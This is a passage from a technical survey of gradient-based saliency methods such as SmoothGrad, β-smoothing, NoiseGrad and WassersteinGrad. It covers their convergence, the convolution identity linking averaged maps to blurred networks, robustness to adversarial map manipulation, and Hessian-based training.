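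Cov(aᵢ, S(a)) / σ²

A SmoothGrad score can be read as the slope of the best linear fit to the network's output over the noisy region, which is a more useful description than "a cleaned-up gradient". A single ReLU at z = 0 shows why this reading is plausible. Half of the noisy copies have slope 1 and half have slope 0, so SmoothGrad gives ½, which is also the slope of the best straight line through the ReLU's outputs under that noise.

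But the two methods approach that limit at very different rates. The C-LIME bound grows with d · ln(d/δ), so the same step from 15 features to 150,528 multiplies it by about 26,000 if all else is fixed. Each C-LIME sample gives a single number, whereas each gradient gives the slopes in all directions.

In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, the two explanations agreed after about 100 samples, far fewer than the bounds require. Both converged faster with less noise and more slowly on a less accurate network (86 per cent instead of 96). However, the networks had only 10 units per hidden layer and the data had between 2 and 15 features, so the experiments are weak evidence of how many maps a photograph needs.

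Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied the same question for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that distributes the output score backwards through the layers. The error again falls as 1/√N. What differs is the constant in front, which depends on the range of values a pixel's score can take. For gradients, their bound on this range multiplies the weight norms of all the layers. For the LRP rule known as LRP-β, it doesn't depend on the weights at all, and with β = 0 the range is simply 1. (This β sets how much negative evidence counts and has nothing to do with the β of softplus.)

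That bound is still too loose for choosing N. Even for β = 0, it requires about 18,400 maps to guarantee that one pixel's average is within 0.01 of its limit with 95 per cent probability. An error of 0.01 is also far larger than the average score, because the scores sum to 1 over 150,528 values.

Binder and colleagues made more informative measurements. For 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, they computed two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 maps and measured the distance between them. Under Gaussian noise, this distance was from about 70 to more than 20,000 times as large for squared gradients as for LRP-β. Most of the difference was due to scale. After they rescaled every average to unit length, the ratio for ResNet-50 was 2.2 to 3.1 with β = 0 and 1.0 to 1.3 with β = 1.

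Before the rescaling, the ratio for squared gradients rose by about half as N went from 25 to 100, but the ratio for Gradient × Input stayed almost constant. Neither ratio would have changed if both sides had followed the square-root law equally well. A likely reason is that squaring lets a few very large gradients dominate the average, so adding maps helps less than the law predicts.

### What a bad setting looks like

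A SmoothGrad picture looks grainy when it averages too few maps. The object may be recognisable, but isolated bright pixels remain, and they appear in different places in a second run with new noise. Averaging more maps will fix this.

Too much noise makes the map smooth but inaccurate. Edges spread into soft patches, small details merge with their surroundings, and the brightest area may lie beside the object. A second run gives nearly the same map, and increasing N only estimates that blurred map more precisely. Lowering σ fixes this. It also helps to count how many noisy copies keep the original predicted class, since a low count means that much of the average comes from images the network classifies differently.

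Larger noise usually makes single maps vary more, so raising σ can bring back the grain at an N that was previously sufficient. It is therefore safer to choose σ first, using a large N, and then reduce N until two runs begin to give noticeably different maps.

### The shape of the noise

Wang and colleagues proposed Uniform Gradient, which follows the same steps but draws the noisy copies from a uniform distribution of radius r around the image instead of a Gaussian one. They took the idea from computer graphics, where Laplacian smoothing evens out a surface by replacing each point with an aggregate of its neighbours. Uniform noise never changes a pixel by more than r, while Gaussian noise occasionally changes one by much more.

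The first experiment compared four maps on undefended networks: the gradient map, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient, each multiplied by the input. It used a ResNet-20 on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) and Flower (64 by 64), and a pre-trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images (224 by 224). Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient each averaged over 50 samples.

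They attacked each map in two ways. The top-k attack from Ghorbani and colleagues tries to push the most salient pixels out of the top ranks, and the manipulation attack from Dombrowski and colleagues steers the map towards a chosen target. Each attack ran for 50 steps and could move every pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255. Wang and colleagues then plotted the damage against the base-2 logarithm of that budget and reported the area under the curve. The logarithm runs from 1 to 4, so dividing an area by 3 gives an average over the budgets. These are the areas for cosine distance, where lower is better:

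| Data and attack | Gradient map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-k | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, manipulation | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Flower, top-k | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Flower, manipulation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet, top-k | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet, manipulation | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

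(The original table labels the Flower row as a second rank correlation, but its values only make sense as cosine distances.)

The benefit is clearest on ImageNet, where Uniform Gradient reduced the average cosine distance from 0.31 to 0.14. It also raised the average overlap with the original top 1,000 pixels under the top-k attack from 0.24 to 0.51. Smoothing helped much less on CIFAR-10, where Integrated Gradients did as well as SmoothGrad.

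Wang and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does better on small images and Uniform Gradient on large ones, and suggested studying the role of dimension in future work. Their noise settings suggest a simpler explanation. For CIFAR-10 and Flower, SmoothGrad used a σ of 10 per cent of the range, or up to about 25 levels, while Uniform Gradient used a radius of 4 levels. If each pixel varies independently within that radius, the standard deviation is 2.3 levels, about a tenth of SmoothGrad's. For ImageNet, both σ and the radius were 20 per cent of the range, so the two kinds of noise were much closer in size.

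A radius of 4 is also small compared with the attack. Once an attacker changes even one pixel by more than 8 levels, the boxes of noisy copies around the original and attacked images no longer overlap, so the two averages have no samples in common. Wider noise protecting better could explain the result just as well as the shape of the noise, so the experiment doesn't show that shape matters.

Uniform Gradient's top-20 overlap on CIFAR-10 also calls for caution. It was 2.94 out of a possible 3, which would mean that the attacks barely changed which pixels the map ranked as most important. That is hard to reconcile with its cosine distance under the top-k attack, which was close to that of the plain gradient map.

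### Keeping or dropping the signs

A pixel's derivative is positive if brightening the pixel raises the class score and negative if brightening it lowers the score. Smilkov and colleagues found that whether this sign is useful depends on the data. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so positive values mark evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background has negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are equally good evidence of a ball. For the photographs in ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer maps.

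The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +3 in half of the noisy copies and −3 in the other half. Averaging first gives 0, which treats the fluctuation as meaningless. Taking absolute values first gives 3, which marks the pixel as highly influential. SmoothGrad averages the signed values and takes absolute values afterwards, if at all, for display. Squaring before averaging, as Binder and colleagues did, gives a map with a different meaning.

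Two other display choices, capping extreme gradients and multiplying the map by the image, can change how the map looks as much as σ does. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a cap the whole map can look almost black. Multiplying by the image makes the map look sharper, but part of that sharpness may come from the image itself. It also hides every pixel with the value 0, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background never appears in the map.

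### Variants of the average

Other methods change either what makes the maps differ or how they are combined. Levine and colleagues also modified SmoothGrad, designing Sparsified SmoothGrad to have a certificate of robustness.

| Method | What varies between the maps | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise on the input | Mean |
| Uniform Gradient | Uniform noise on the input | Mean |
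| AdaptGrad | Noise on the input, at an adaptive level | Mean |
| NoiseGrad | Noise on the network's weights | Mean |
| FusionGrad | Noise on the input and on the weights | Mean |
| VarGrad | Noise on the input | Variance |
| MeTFA | Noise on the input | Median |
| WassersteinGrad | Noise on the input | Average based on optimal transport |

AdaptGrad addresses a weakness of a fixed σ, which is that a noise level that suits one image or pixel can be wrong for another. Half of all Gaussian noise values push a completely black pixel below zero, outside the valid range for an image, while the same noise usually leaves a mid-grey pixel within that range.

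NoiseGrad leaves the image unchanged and multiplies every weight in the network by a random number close to 1. It does this several times, computes a map from each altered network, and averages the maps. The original network still makes the predictions, but the explanation now describes the slightly altered copies. Bykov and colleagues recommend adding enough noise to lose about 5 per cent of the network's advantage over guessing. For a ten-class network with 90 per cent accuracy, that means increasing the noise until accuracy falls to 86 per cent. This rule is easier to justify than a noise percentage chosen by eye, but it requires labelled data. Bykov and colleagues found that averaging over 10 altered networks was sufficient.

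FusionGrad adds both kinds of noise, each at half its usual level. It computes a map for every pair of noisy input and noisy network, so ten of each would require 100 backward passes. Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The background carries no information about the class, so a good map should highlight the digit. They measured localisation as the share of top-ranked pixels that fall in the digit's region.

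| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

The gains in stability are large, but those in faithfulness are small relative to a standard deviation of about 0.15. The stability result didn't hold in a later comparison. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) reports a maximum sensitivity of 0.95 for the gradient map, 0.64 for SmoothGrad and 0.86 for FusionGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50. The absolute values aren't comparable between the two papers, but the order of SmoothGrad and FusionGrad is reversed. The papers used different data, networks and possibly noise settings, so the cause of the reversal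 is unclear. It therefore makes sense to test FusionGrad on one's own network before committing to the extra passes.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also propose a way to avoid sampling. During the backward pass, a ReLU lets the gradient through if its input z is positive and blocks it otherwise. If z varied with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the ReLU would let the gradient through with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their method replaces the on-off decision with this probability and softens max pooling in a similar way. This approximates an average over noisy inputs in a single backward pass if the units vary independently, which they rarely do. The method's maximum sensitivity in the same test was 0.12.

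The remaining variants replace the mean. MeTFA takes the median of each pixel's scores, so one extreme map can't dominate. If five maps give a pixel the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 40, the mean is 8.8 and the median is 1. But the median can erase the salient region when it moves from map to map. Suppose three maps of a five-pixel strip are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Their mean is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), a blur that matches none of them, and their median is zero everywhere.

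Essafouri and colleagues found this kind of movement in the weather-forecasting network mentioned earlier and designed WassersteinGrad to handle it. Their maps attributed the rain predicted around Paris to high-altitude wind over France, on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. Noise that barely affected the forecast moved the map's centre of mass by 10 to 15 kilometres on average. When the network fed its own forecasts back in to predict five hours ahead, the shift reached about 115 kilometres. If noise moves the peaks instead of just changing their height, averaging more samples can't remove the blur.

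WassersteinGrad takes the absolute values of each noisy map and rescales them to sum to 1. It then looks for the map with the smallest total transport cost to all the others, using the squared-distance cost described earlier. For the three strips, the result is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), a single peak in the middle position. An approximation makes the calculation feasible on large grids. With 20 noisy copies, the method took 1.96 times as long as SmoothGrad.

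On 100 heavy-rain events, WassersteinGrad reduced changes in the direction of the map by a factor of about 21 compared with SmoothGrad for forecasts one hour ahead. The evidence that its maps are more faithful is much weaker. For forecasts five hours ahead, the faithfulness scores were 0.762 for WassersteinGrad and 0.757 for SmoothGrad, with standard errors of about 0.016. WassersteinGrad also discards the signs, although a second version restores them by using the result as a mask over the ordinary gradient map.

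All of these tests used one weather model, and the transport average may be less suitable for photographs. Suppose noise makes a network switch between two objects at opposite ends of the strip, so that half of the maps are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The ordinary mean correctly shows both objects at half strength, but the transport average puts a single peak in the middle, where every map is zero.

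## When an averaged map is the exact map of a smoother network

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input and leaves the deployed network unchanged. With infinitely many copies, the average is exactly the plain gradient map of a different, smoother network. Wang and colleagues proved this for every level of Gaussian noise. But the result holds only under conditions that several common variants of SmoothGrad violate.

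### The identity and its proof

Define the blurred score at x as the average class score over noisy copies of x:

S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ξ)], with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Mathematicians call this the convolution of S with a Gaussian. It is the Gaussian blur of photo-editing software, applied to the decision surface instead of the picture. The identity is

E[∇S(x + ξ)] = ∇S_σ(x)

The left side is the SmoothGrad map with infinitely many samples, and the right side is the gradient map of the blurred score. For the proof, write z = x + ξ and let q be the density of the noise, so that S_σ(x) = ∫ S(z) q(z − x) dz. The image x now appears only inside the Gaussian density, whose gradient with respect to x is the density itself times (z − x)/σ². Therefore

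∇S_σ(x) = E[(z − x) · S(z)] / σ²

Integration by parts then moves the derivative from the Gaussian onto S. The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian decays faster than the score can grow, which leaves E[∇S(z)].

The intermediate formula is the covariance that gives the limit SmoothGrad and C-LIME share. It contains no derivative of S, so the blurred score has a gradient everywhere, even where S has a corner. By the same argument, the blurred score has derivatives of every order.

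The proof requires S to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that the score's rate of change is bounded near any point. Sarpong and Commey instead require that the gradient grow no faster than a polynomial. A ReLU network with a raw class score satisfies both conditions because it is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces. The corners between pieces don't affect the average, since a noisy copy lands on one with probability zero.

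When a function has jumps, its average gradient can differ from the gradient of the blurred function. For example, the function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x has zero slope on both sides of its jump, so its average gradient is zero at every noise level. But the blurred function rises gradually from 0 to 1, and with σ = 0.5 its slope at the jump is about 0.8. A network that rounds its activations to a few levels has jumps of this kind, and SmoothGrad would leave out their effect.

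### A corner before and after the blur

For a single ReLU, the blurred slope at x is the probability that x + ξ is positive, which is Φ(x/σ). As x goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1. The blurred slope rises from 0.16 to 0.84 with σ = 0.1, and only from 0.42 to 0.58 with σ = 0.5.

In the two-unit network from the first section, a step of less than 0.02 changed the gradient from (0.71, −0.71) to (1.41, 0). With σ = 0.5, the blurred network's gradients at the same two points are (1.04, −0.34) and (1.05, −0.33), so the same step changes the map by a vector of length 0.012 instead of 1. Both blurred maps are close to the midpoint of the two original maps, so the second feature gets about a third of the first feature's score at either point.

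The blur also changes the scores. At the corner of the ReLU, blurring with σ = 0.5 raises the output from 0 to 0.2. The averaged map is therefore the exact map of a function whose outputs differ from the deployed network's, so it may not describe that network.

The identity also holds for uniform noise, and Wang and colleagues use it for Uniform Gradient by swapping the gradient and the average in the same way. Blurring a ReLU with this noise makes its slope rise linearly from 0 at x = −r to 1 at x = r. The gradient no longer jumps, but the curvature jumps at −r and r.

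The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports an apparently contrary conclusion by Seo and colleagues, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. A Taylor expansion makes this plausible, because it shows SmoothGrad adding higher derivatives to the gradient. If S has enough derivatives, the average gradient equals ∇S(x) plus σ²/2 times a combination of third derivatives, plus higher-order terms. But the expansion fails for ReLU networks. At x = 0.1, all derivatives of a ReLU beyond the first are zero, so the series gives an average slope of 1, whereas the true average with σ = 0.5 is 0.58. The convolution identity doesn't need those derivatives and gives 0.58.

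### Finite samples, absolute values and other rules

Agarwal and colleagues define the expected SmoothGrad map and the average over a finite sample separately. If the same N noise patterns are used for every image, the finite average is also an exact gradient map. It is the gradient of (1/N) · Σᵢ S(x + ξᵢ), the average of N shifted copies of the score. For a ReLU network, this function still has kinks. Ten samples replace the ReLU's jump in slope from 0 to 1 with ten jumps of 0.1 at different places, so a short step usually crosses only a few of them, but the curvature at each one is still infinite. If every image gets fresh noise, the maps of two images come from two different functions, and the sampling error discussed earlier is added to any real difference between them.

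Taking absolute values before averaging breaks the identity. For S(x) = |x| at x = 0, half of the noisy copies have slope −1 and half have slope +1. The signed slopes average to 0, which is the slope of the blurred function at its rounded bottom, but the absolute slopes average to 1.

Sarpong and Commey, who define SmoothGrad with absolute values, conclude that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model. This claim is slightly too strong for a single input, because a constant slope of 1 is the slope of the function x. With two inputs it can be true. For S(x) = x₁x₂ the gradient is (x₂, x₁), so averaging the absolute values gives (m(x₂), m(x₁)), where m(t) is the mean of |t + ξ|. For a map to be a gradient, the derivative of its first entry with respect to x₂ must equal the derivative of its second with respect to x₁. Here these are m′(x₂) and m′(x₁), which differ whenever x₁ and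 x₂ do, so no function has this map as its gradient. Taking absolute values after averaging, for display, avoids the problem.

Multiplying by the input needs the same care. If one averages the Gradient × Input maps of the noisy copies, the result for feature i is

xᵢ · ∂S_σ/∂xᵢ + σ² · ∂²S_σ/∂xᵢ²

The first term is the Gradient × Input map of the blurred network, and the second is an extra contribution from that network's curvature. At the corner of a ReLU with σ = 0.5, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.2. Averaging the gradients before multiplying by the clean image removes the extra term. For Integrated Gradients, the adjustment is to add the same noise to the baseline as to the image. This shifts the whole straight line from baseline to image by the same amount, so the average is exactly the Integrated Gradients map of the blurred network, and its scores add up to S_σ(x) − S_σ(x′).

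### β-smoothing

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups many saliency methods by how they build a smooth surrogate, a smoother stand-in for the network. Input noise is one way, noise on the weights is another, and changing the network's structure is a third. β-smoothing, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019, belongs to the last group. It rounds the network's corners directly:

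1. Run the original network on the image and note the predicted class.
2. Copy the network with all its weights and biases, and replace every ReLU in the copy with softplusᵦ.
3. Run the copy on the same image and compute the map for the class from step 1 with the chosen attribution rule.
4. Show this map beside the original network's prediction.

Using the copy for predictions too would count as smoothing the network, and training with softplus from the start goes further.

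Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well. On images that an attacker had manipulated, lowering β restored the original maps for all six of their attribution methods. Raising SmoothGrad's σ had the same effect. At small β, the gradient maps also resembled those of layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution.

A β that works well for one network can work poorly for another. Dombrowski and colleagues also used softplus inside their attack, where they raised β from 10 to 100 for most architectures. DenseNet-121 needed 30 to 300, because at smaller values its softplus maps no longer resembled the ReLU maps. β-smoothing also leaves max pooling unchanged, so a network with max pooling keeps the kinks that pooling causes.

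### The equivalence for one unit

For a single ReLU unit, β-smoothing is SmoothGrad with a different kind of noise. The slope of softplusᵦ at z is 1/(1 + exp(−βz)). This is also the probability that a random number ε falls below z, if ε has the logistic distribution with density

pᵦ(ε) = β / (exp(βε/2) + exp(−βε/2))²

This is a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. The slope of ReLU(z − ε) is 1 if ε is below z and 0 otherwise, so its average over the noise is that same probability. The two slopes are therefore equal at every z.

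Now let the unit have an image as its input, S(x) = ReLU(w·x). Only the component of the noise along w affects the unit, and a step of length ε in that direction changes w·x by ‖w‖ε. If that component has density pᵦ, then

E[∇S(x − ε)] = w / (1 + exp(−β(w·x)/‖w‖))

The right side is the gradient of softplus(w·x) with the parameter β/‖w‖. This is the theorem of Dombrowski and colleagues, with one correction. Their proof adds independent logistic noise to each pixel and assumes that the noise component along w is also logistic. That is exactly true only if w has a single non-zero entry, because a weighted sum of two or more independent logistic variables isn't logistic. The error is small in practice. When many pixels contribute similarly, the sum is nearly Gaussian, and the cumulative probabilities of a logistic and a Gaussian with the same standard deviation differ by at most about 0.023.

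To compare β-smoothing with SmoothGrad, one has to convert β to σ. The answer depends on which property of the two rounded corners should match:

| Property to match | σ for a given β |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | π/(√3β) ≈ 1.81/β |
| Height of the curve at the corner | ln 2 · √(2π)/β ≈ 1.74/β |
| Curvature at the corner | 4/(√(2π)β) ≈ 1.60/β |

Dombrowski and colleagues give the second value as their normal approximation, about 4 per cent below the exact standard deviation. They call it a variance, but it is a standard deviation. For β = 10 it is 0.17, and a reader who treated it as a variance and took its square root would get 0.42.

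These values of σ measure noise on the unit's input, w·x. Dividing by ‖w‖ converts them to noise on the image. With β = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, the equivalent image noise is 1.81, almost twice the range of an image with values from 0 to 1. With ‖w‖ = 10 it is 0.18, or 18 per cent of that range, which is within the 10 to 20 per cent that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad. The same β can therefore produce mild or extreme smoothing, depending on the weights.

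### Why the proof stops at one layer

The equivalence already weakens when a layer has several units. SmoothGrad applies the same image noise to all of them, while β-smoothing rounds the corner in each unit's activation function by the same amount. If one unit's weight vector is ten times as long as another's, the same β corresponds to a tenth as much image noise for the unit with the longer vector, so no single σ reproduces β-smoothing for both.

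A second layer causes a more serious problem. The noise that reaches it has already passed through the first layer's ReLUs, so the noise is asymmetric, its size depends on the image, and it is correlated between units that share inputs. A gradient through two layers also contains a product of slopes, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

Applying a ReLU twice gives the same function as applying it once, because the first application already sets negative inputs to 0. SmoothGrad depends only on the function, so its score at x = 0 is ½ in both cases. β-smoothing gives different scores because it depends on how the network computes the function. With two ReLUs, the first softplus has slope ½ at x = 0 and outputs (ln 2)/β instead of 0. The second softplus has slope 2/3 at that value, so the score is ½ · 2/3 = 1/3. With n ReLUs in a row, the score is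 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of β.

β-smoothing thus lacks what Sarpong and Commey list as implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function get the same maps. SmoothGrad has it. Real networks don't usually stack bare ReLUs, but they do stack layers, and every inactive softplus passes a small positive value to the next one.

Dombrowski and colleagues say that their theorem holds for one layer only, and that in deeper networks the two methods give visually similar maps. Wang and colleagues present the convolution identity as a generalisation of the theorem to arbitrary networks. The identity does generalise the statement about SmoothGrad, but it doesn't show that the softplus copy of a deep network is close to the blurred network.

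### The 2019 comparison

Dombrowski and colleagues also compared the two methods by running 100 targeted attacks each on the ordinary, SmoothGrad and β-smoothed versions of the gradient map and the layer-wise relevance propagation map. This time the attacker knew about the smoothing and aimed at the smoothed map. SmoothGrad averaged 10 noisy copies, and β was 0.8.

Both kinds of smoothed map resembled the attacker's target less than the ordinary maps did, although the attacker had changed the images at least as much. SmoothGrad and β-smoothing gave about equal results, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. In a separate comparison, β-smoothing made all six attribution methods harder to manipulate.

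The claim of equal robustness is based on attacks with different settings. Both attacks on SmoothGrad ran for 1,500 steps, while most of those on β-smoothed maps ran for 500 or fewer, and the step sizes also differed. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a smoother surface may need fewer steps, but a longer search might have shown a difference between the methods. The similarity measure also compared each manipulated map with the attacker's target, so it doesn't show whether an attack that missed its target still ruined the original map.

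### Softening the gates on the way back

Semantic Pullbacks, a method from Satkiewicz and colleagues, is a third way to avoid sampling. In the backward pass, it replaces a ReLU's on-off decision with Φ(z/τ), where the temperature τ plays the role of σ. The forward pass stays exactly as it is in the deployed network, whereas β-smoothing uses a copy of the network that computes new activations, and errors can build up from layer to layer.

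With τ = 0.6, the value used in the experiments, a unit passes on 43 per cent of the backward signal at z = −0.1 and 57 per cent at z = 0.1. For max pooling, the method gives each value z in a window a share of the signal proportional to exp(z/τ), with τ = 0.3. If a window contains only the values 1.0 and 0.9, the shares are 58 and 42 per cent, so the signal no longer switches entirely from one to the other when noise swaps their order.

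For a single layer whose weight vectors all have length 1, the soft gates give exactly the SmoothGrad limit with σ = τ. In deeper networks, the justification relies on the units varying independently. The stack of ReLUs violates this assumption as badly as possible, because its gates all open and close together. These are the scores at x = 0, for any σ, β or τ:

| ReLUs in a row | SmoothGrad limit | β-smoothing | Soft backward gates |
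|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The failure in this example doesn't establish how well the method works on real networks. Besides ResNet-50, Satkiewicz and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, another convolutional network, and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT), a network based on attention. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the map's scores for altered patches correlate with the resulting changes in the class score.

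| Network | Measure | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Soft backward gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| VGG-11 | Infidelity | 100.1 | 52.0 | 16.3 |
| VGG-11 | Faithfulness correlation | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| VGG-11 | Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
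| PVT | Infidelity | 8.9 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| PVT | Faithfulness correlation | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| PVT | Maximum sensitivity | 1.03 | 0.57 | 1.07 |

On the convolutional networks, one backward pass with soft gates beat SmoothGrad on every measure in the table. Infidelity improved greatly, but it can change with the scale of a map. Faithfulness correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, improved much less.

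On the transformer, the soft gates did not improve stability, and SmoothGrad was clearly better. Satkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is less plausible in networks with attention, and they did not soften the attention layers.

They also combined the two ideas by averaging soft-gated maps over noisy copies. On ResNet-50 this made the maps worse, raising the maximum sensitivity from 0.12 to 0.22 and the infidelity from 6.0 to 8.1. This is possibly because each average added its own sampling error.

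### How much the blur guarantees

Because the blurred score has bounded curvature, Wang and colleagues could prove a limit on how fast the SmoothGrad map changes. If |S| never exceeds F for any input, the map's Lipschitz constant is at most 2F/σ². The proof writes the Hessian of the blurred score as

E[((z − x)(z − x)ᵀ − σ²I) · S(z)] / σ⁴

and bounds the two parts separately. In any direction, the squared noise averages σ², so each part contributes at most F/σ².

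The score must be bounded by F even outside the valid pixel range, because Gaussian noise can push pixel values arbitrarily far beyond it. Softmax probabilities meet this condition with F = 1, but the raw scores of a ReLU network usually don't because they grow without limit.

With F = 1 and σ = 0.1, on an input scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 200. If an attacker changes every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 2 levels out of 255, the change has length (2/255) · √150,528, or about 3.0, so the bound allows the map to change by about 600.

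The formula E[(z − x) · S(z)]/σ² also limits the length of a SmoothGrad map to about 0.8F/σ, which is 8 here. Two such maps can't differ by more than 16, so a limit of 600 adds no information.

The same comparison works for any F and σ. The Lipschitz bound is informative only if the two images are less than about 0.8σ apart. For the 2-level attack, σ would therefore have to exceed 3.8, nearly four times the full range of pixel values, and noise that large would hide the image completely. With σ = 0.1, the bound is informative only if every pixel value changes by less than about a twentieth of one brightness level.

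A tighter proof helps only a little. Bounding both parts of the Hessian together reduces the constant from 2 to 0.97, and subtracting ½ from a probability halves F without changing the gradient. Together, these changes lower the bound for σ = 0.1 from 200 to 48, but the 2-level attack would still require a σ of about 1.8.

The SmoothGrad limit has a finite Lipschitz constant at any positive noise level, whereas the gradient map of a ReLU network has none. This guarantee is qualitative, and useful numerical certificates need other methods, such as randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's predictions over noisy inputs.

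### The rule for choosing σ

Wang and colleagues also derived a rule for how much noise is enough, based on their first theorem, which is about the plain gradient map. In that theorem, they claim that if a score S is L-Lipschitz near x, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, then the Lipschitz constant λ of the gradient map is at most proportional to L.

The proof picks the nearby input x* at which the ratio of map change to distance is largest. Both gradients have length at most L, so

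λ ≤ 2L / ‖x − x*‖

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that λ is proportional to L, but the distance in the denominator varies, and x* can be extremely close to x. A single ReLU has L = 1, but its λ grows without limit as x approaches the corner, as the Lipschitz estimate did for the two-unit network.

The proof also assumes that the gradient is continuous, which excludes ReLU networks, the kind the paper is mainly about. The theorem is false even for smooth functions, because a limit on a function's slope doesn't limit how fast the slope changes. For example, sin(kx)/k has slope cos(kx), so L = 1 for every k, but the slope can change at a rate of k, so λ reaches 100 for k = 100.

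The rule for σ compares this bound with the one for SmoothGrad. If

σ > √(δF/L)

then, within a distance δ of the image, the upper bound for SmoothGrad is smaller than the upper bound for the gradient map. A smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller actual change. For a linear score, the gradient map never changes, and the rule still prescribes a noise level at which SmoothGrad supposedly has the advantage.

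Between two nearby inputs, the plain gradient map can change by at most 2L, and SmoothGrad by at most 2Fδ/σ². The inequality is valid when read as the condition for SmoothGrad's limit to be the lower of the two. With F = 1, the 2-level attack on ImageNet and σ = 0.2, this requires L to be greater than 76. But at that noise level no SmoothGrad map is longer than 4, so SmoothGrad's limit can be below 2L and still be too loose to be useful.

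Wang and colleagues didn't use the rule to set the noise in their experiments. They used more noise for ImageNet than for the smaller images because it gave clearer pictures. Their measurements of SmoothGrad's robustness don't depend on the faulty theorem, and measurement is also the better way to choose σ. A user can raise σ step by step on their own network, checking at each level how much the map changes under attack and how well it still predicts the network's responses.

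## Training a network with a smoother decision surface

Training can reduce the deployed network's own curvature, which makes its ordinary saliency maps steadier without the softened copy of the network used in β-smoothing or the averaging used in SmoothGrad. This training takes more computation and sometimes lowers accuracy.

### Three ways to lower the Hessian norm

According to the 2020 bound of Dombrowski and colleagues, the gradient map changes between two images by at most the largest Hessian norm along the path times the length of the path. The norm here is the Frobenius norm ‖H‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A second bound connects it to the network's design. For a fully connected network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L,

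‖H‖ ≤ a₂ · Σₘ a₁^(L+m−2) · (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖²) · (‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖)

where a₁ and a₂ are the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function, and m runs from 1 to L. Term m accounts for the bend in layer m's activations. The weights up to that layer appear squared because a bend contributes in proportion to the square of how fast its own input changes.

Softplus has a₁ = 1 and a₂ = β/4, which leaves three ways to reduce ‖H‖:

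- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so lowers the norms ‖Wₗ‖. It also helps ReLU networks, whose bound depends on the weights and the number of kinks.
- Training with softplus in place of ReLU, with a small β, lowers a₂.
- A Hessian penalty adds ζ · ‖H(x)‖² to the training loss for every training image x, where ζ sets the strength. It requires softplus, since the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere.

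The bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the Hessian norm. For one six-layer softplus network, it is about 10¹⁸ if every layer has the network's average weight norm of 30, while the measured Hessian norm averaged about 500.

In practice, training did not undo the benefit of a small β, although it could have done so by rescaling the weights. Without weight decay, the average weight norm stayed between 27 and 31 as β decreased from 10 to 0.5, and the Hessian norm fell from 504 to 39.

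### Estimating the norm with one random vector

The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, and computing all of them takes one backward pass per pixel value. That is far too slow to repeat for every training image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead draw a random vector v, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and use

E[‖Hv‖²] = ‖H‖²

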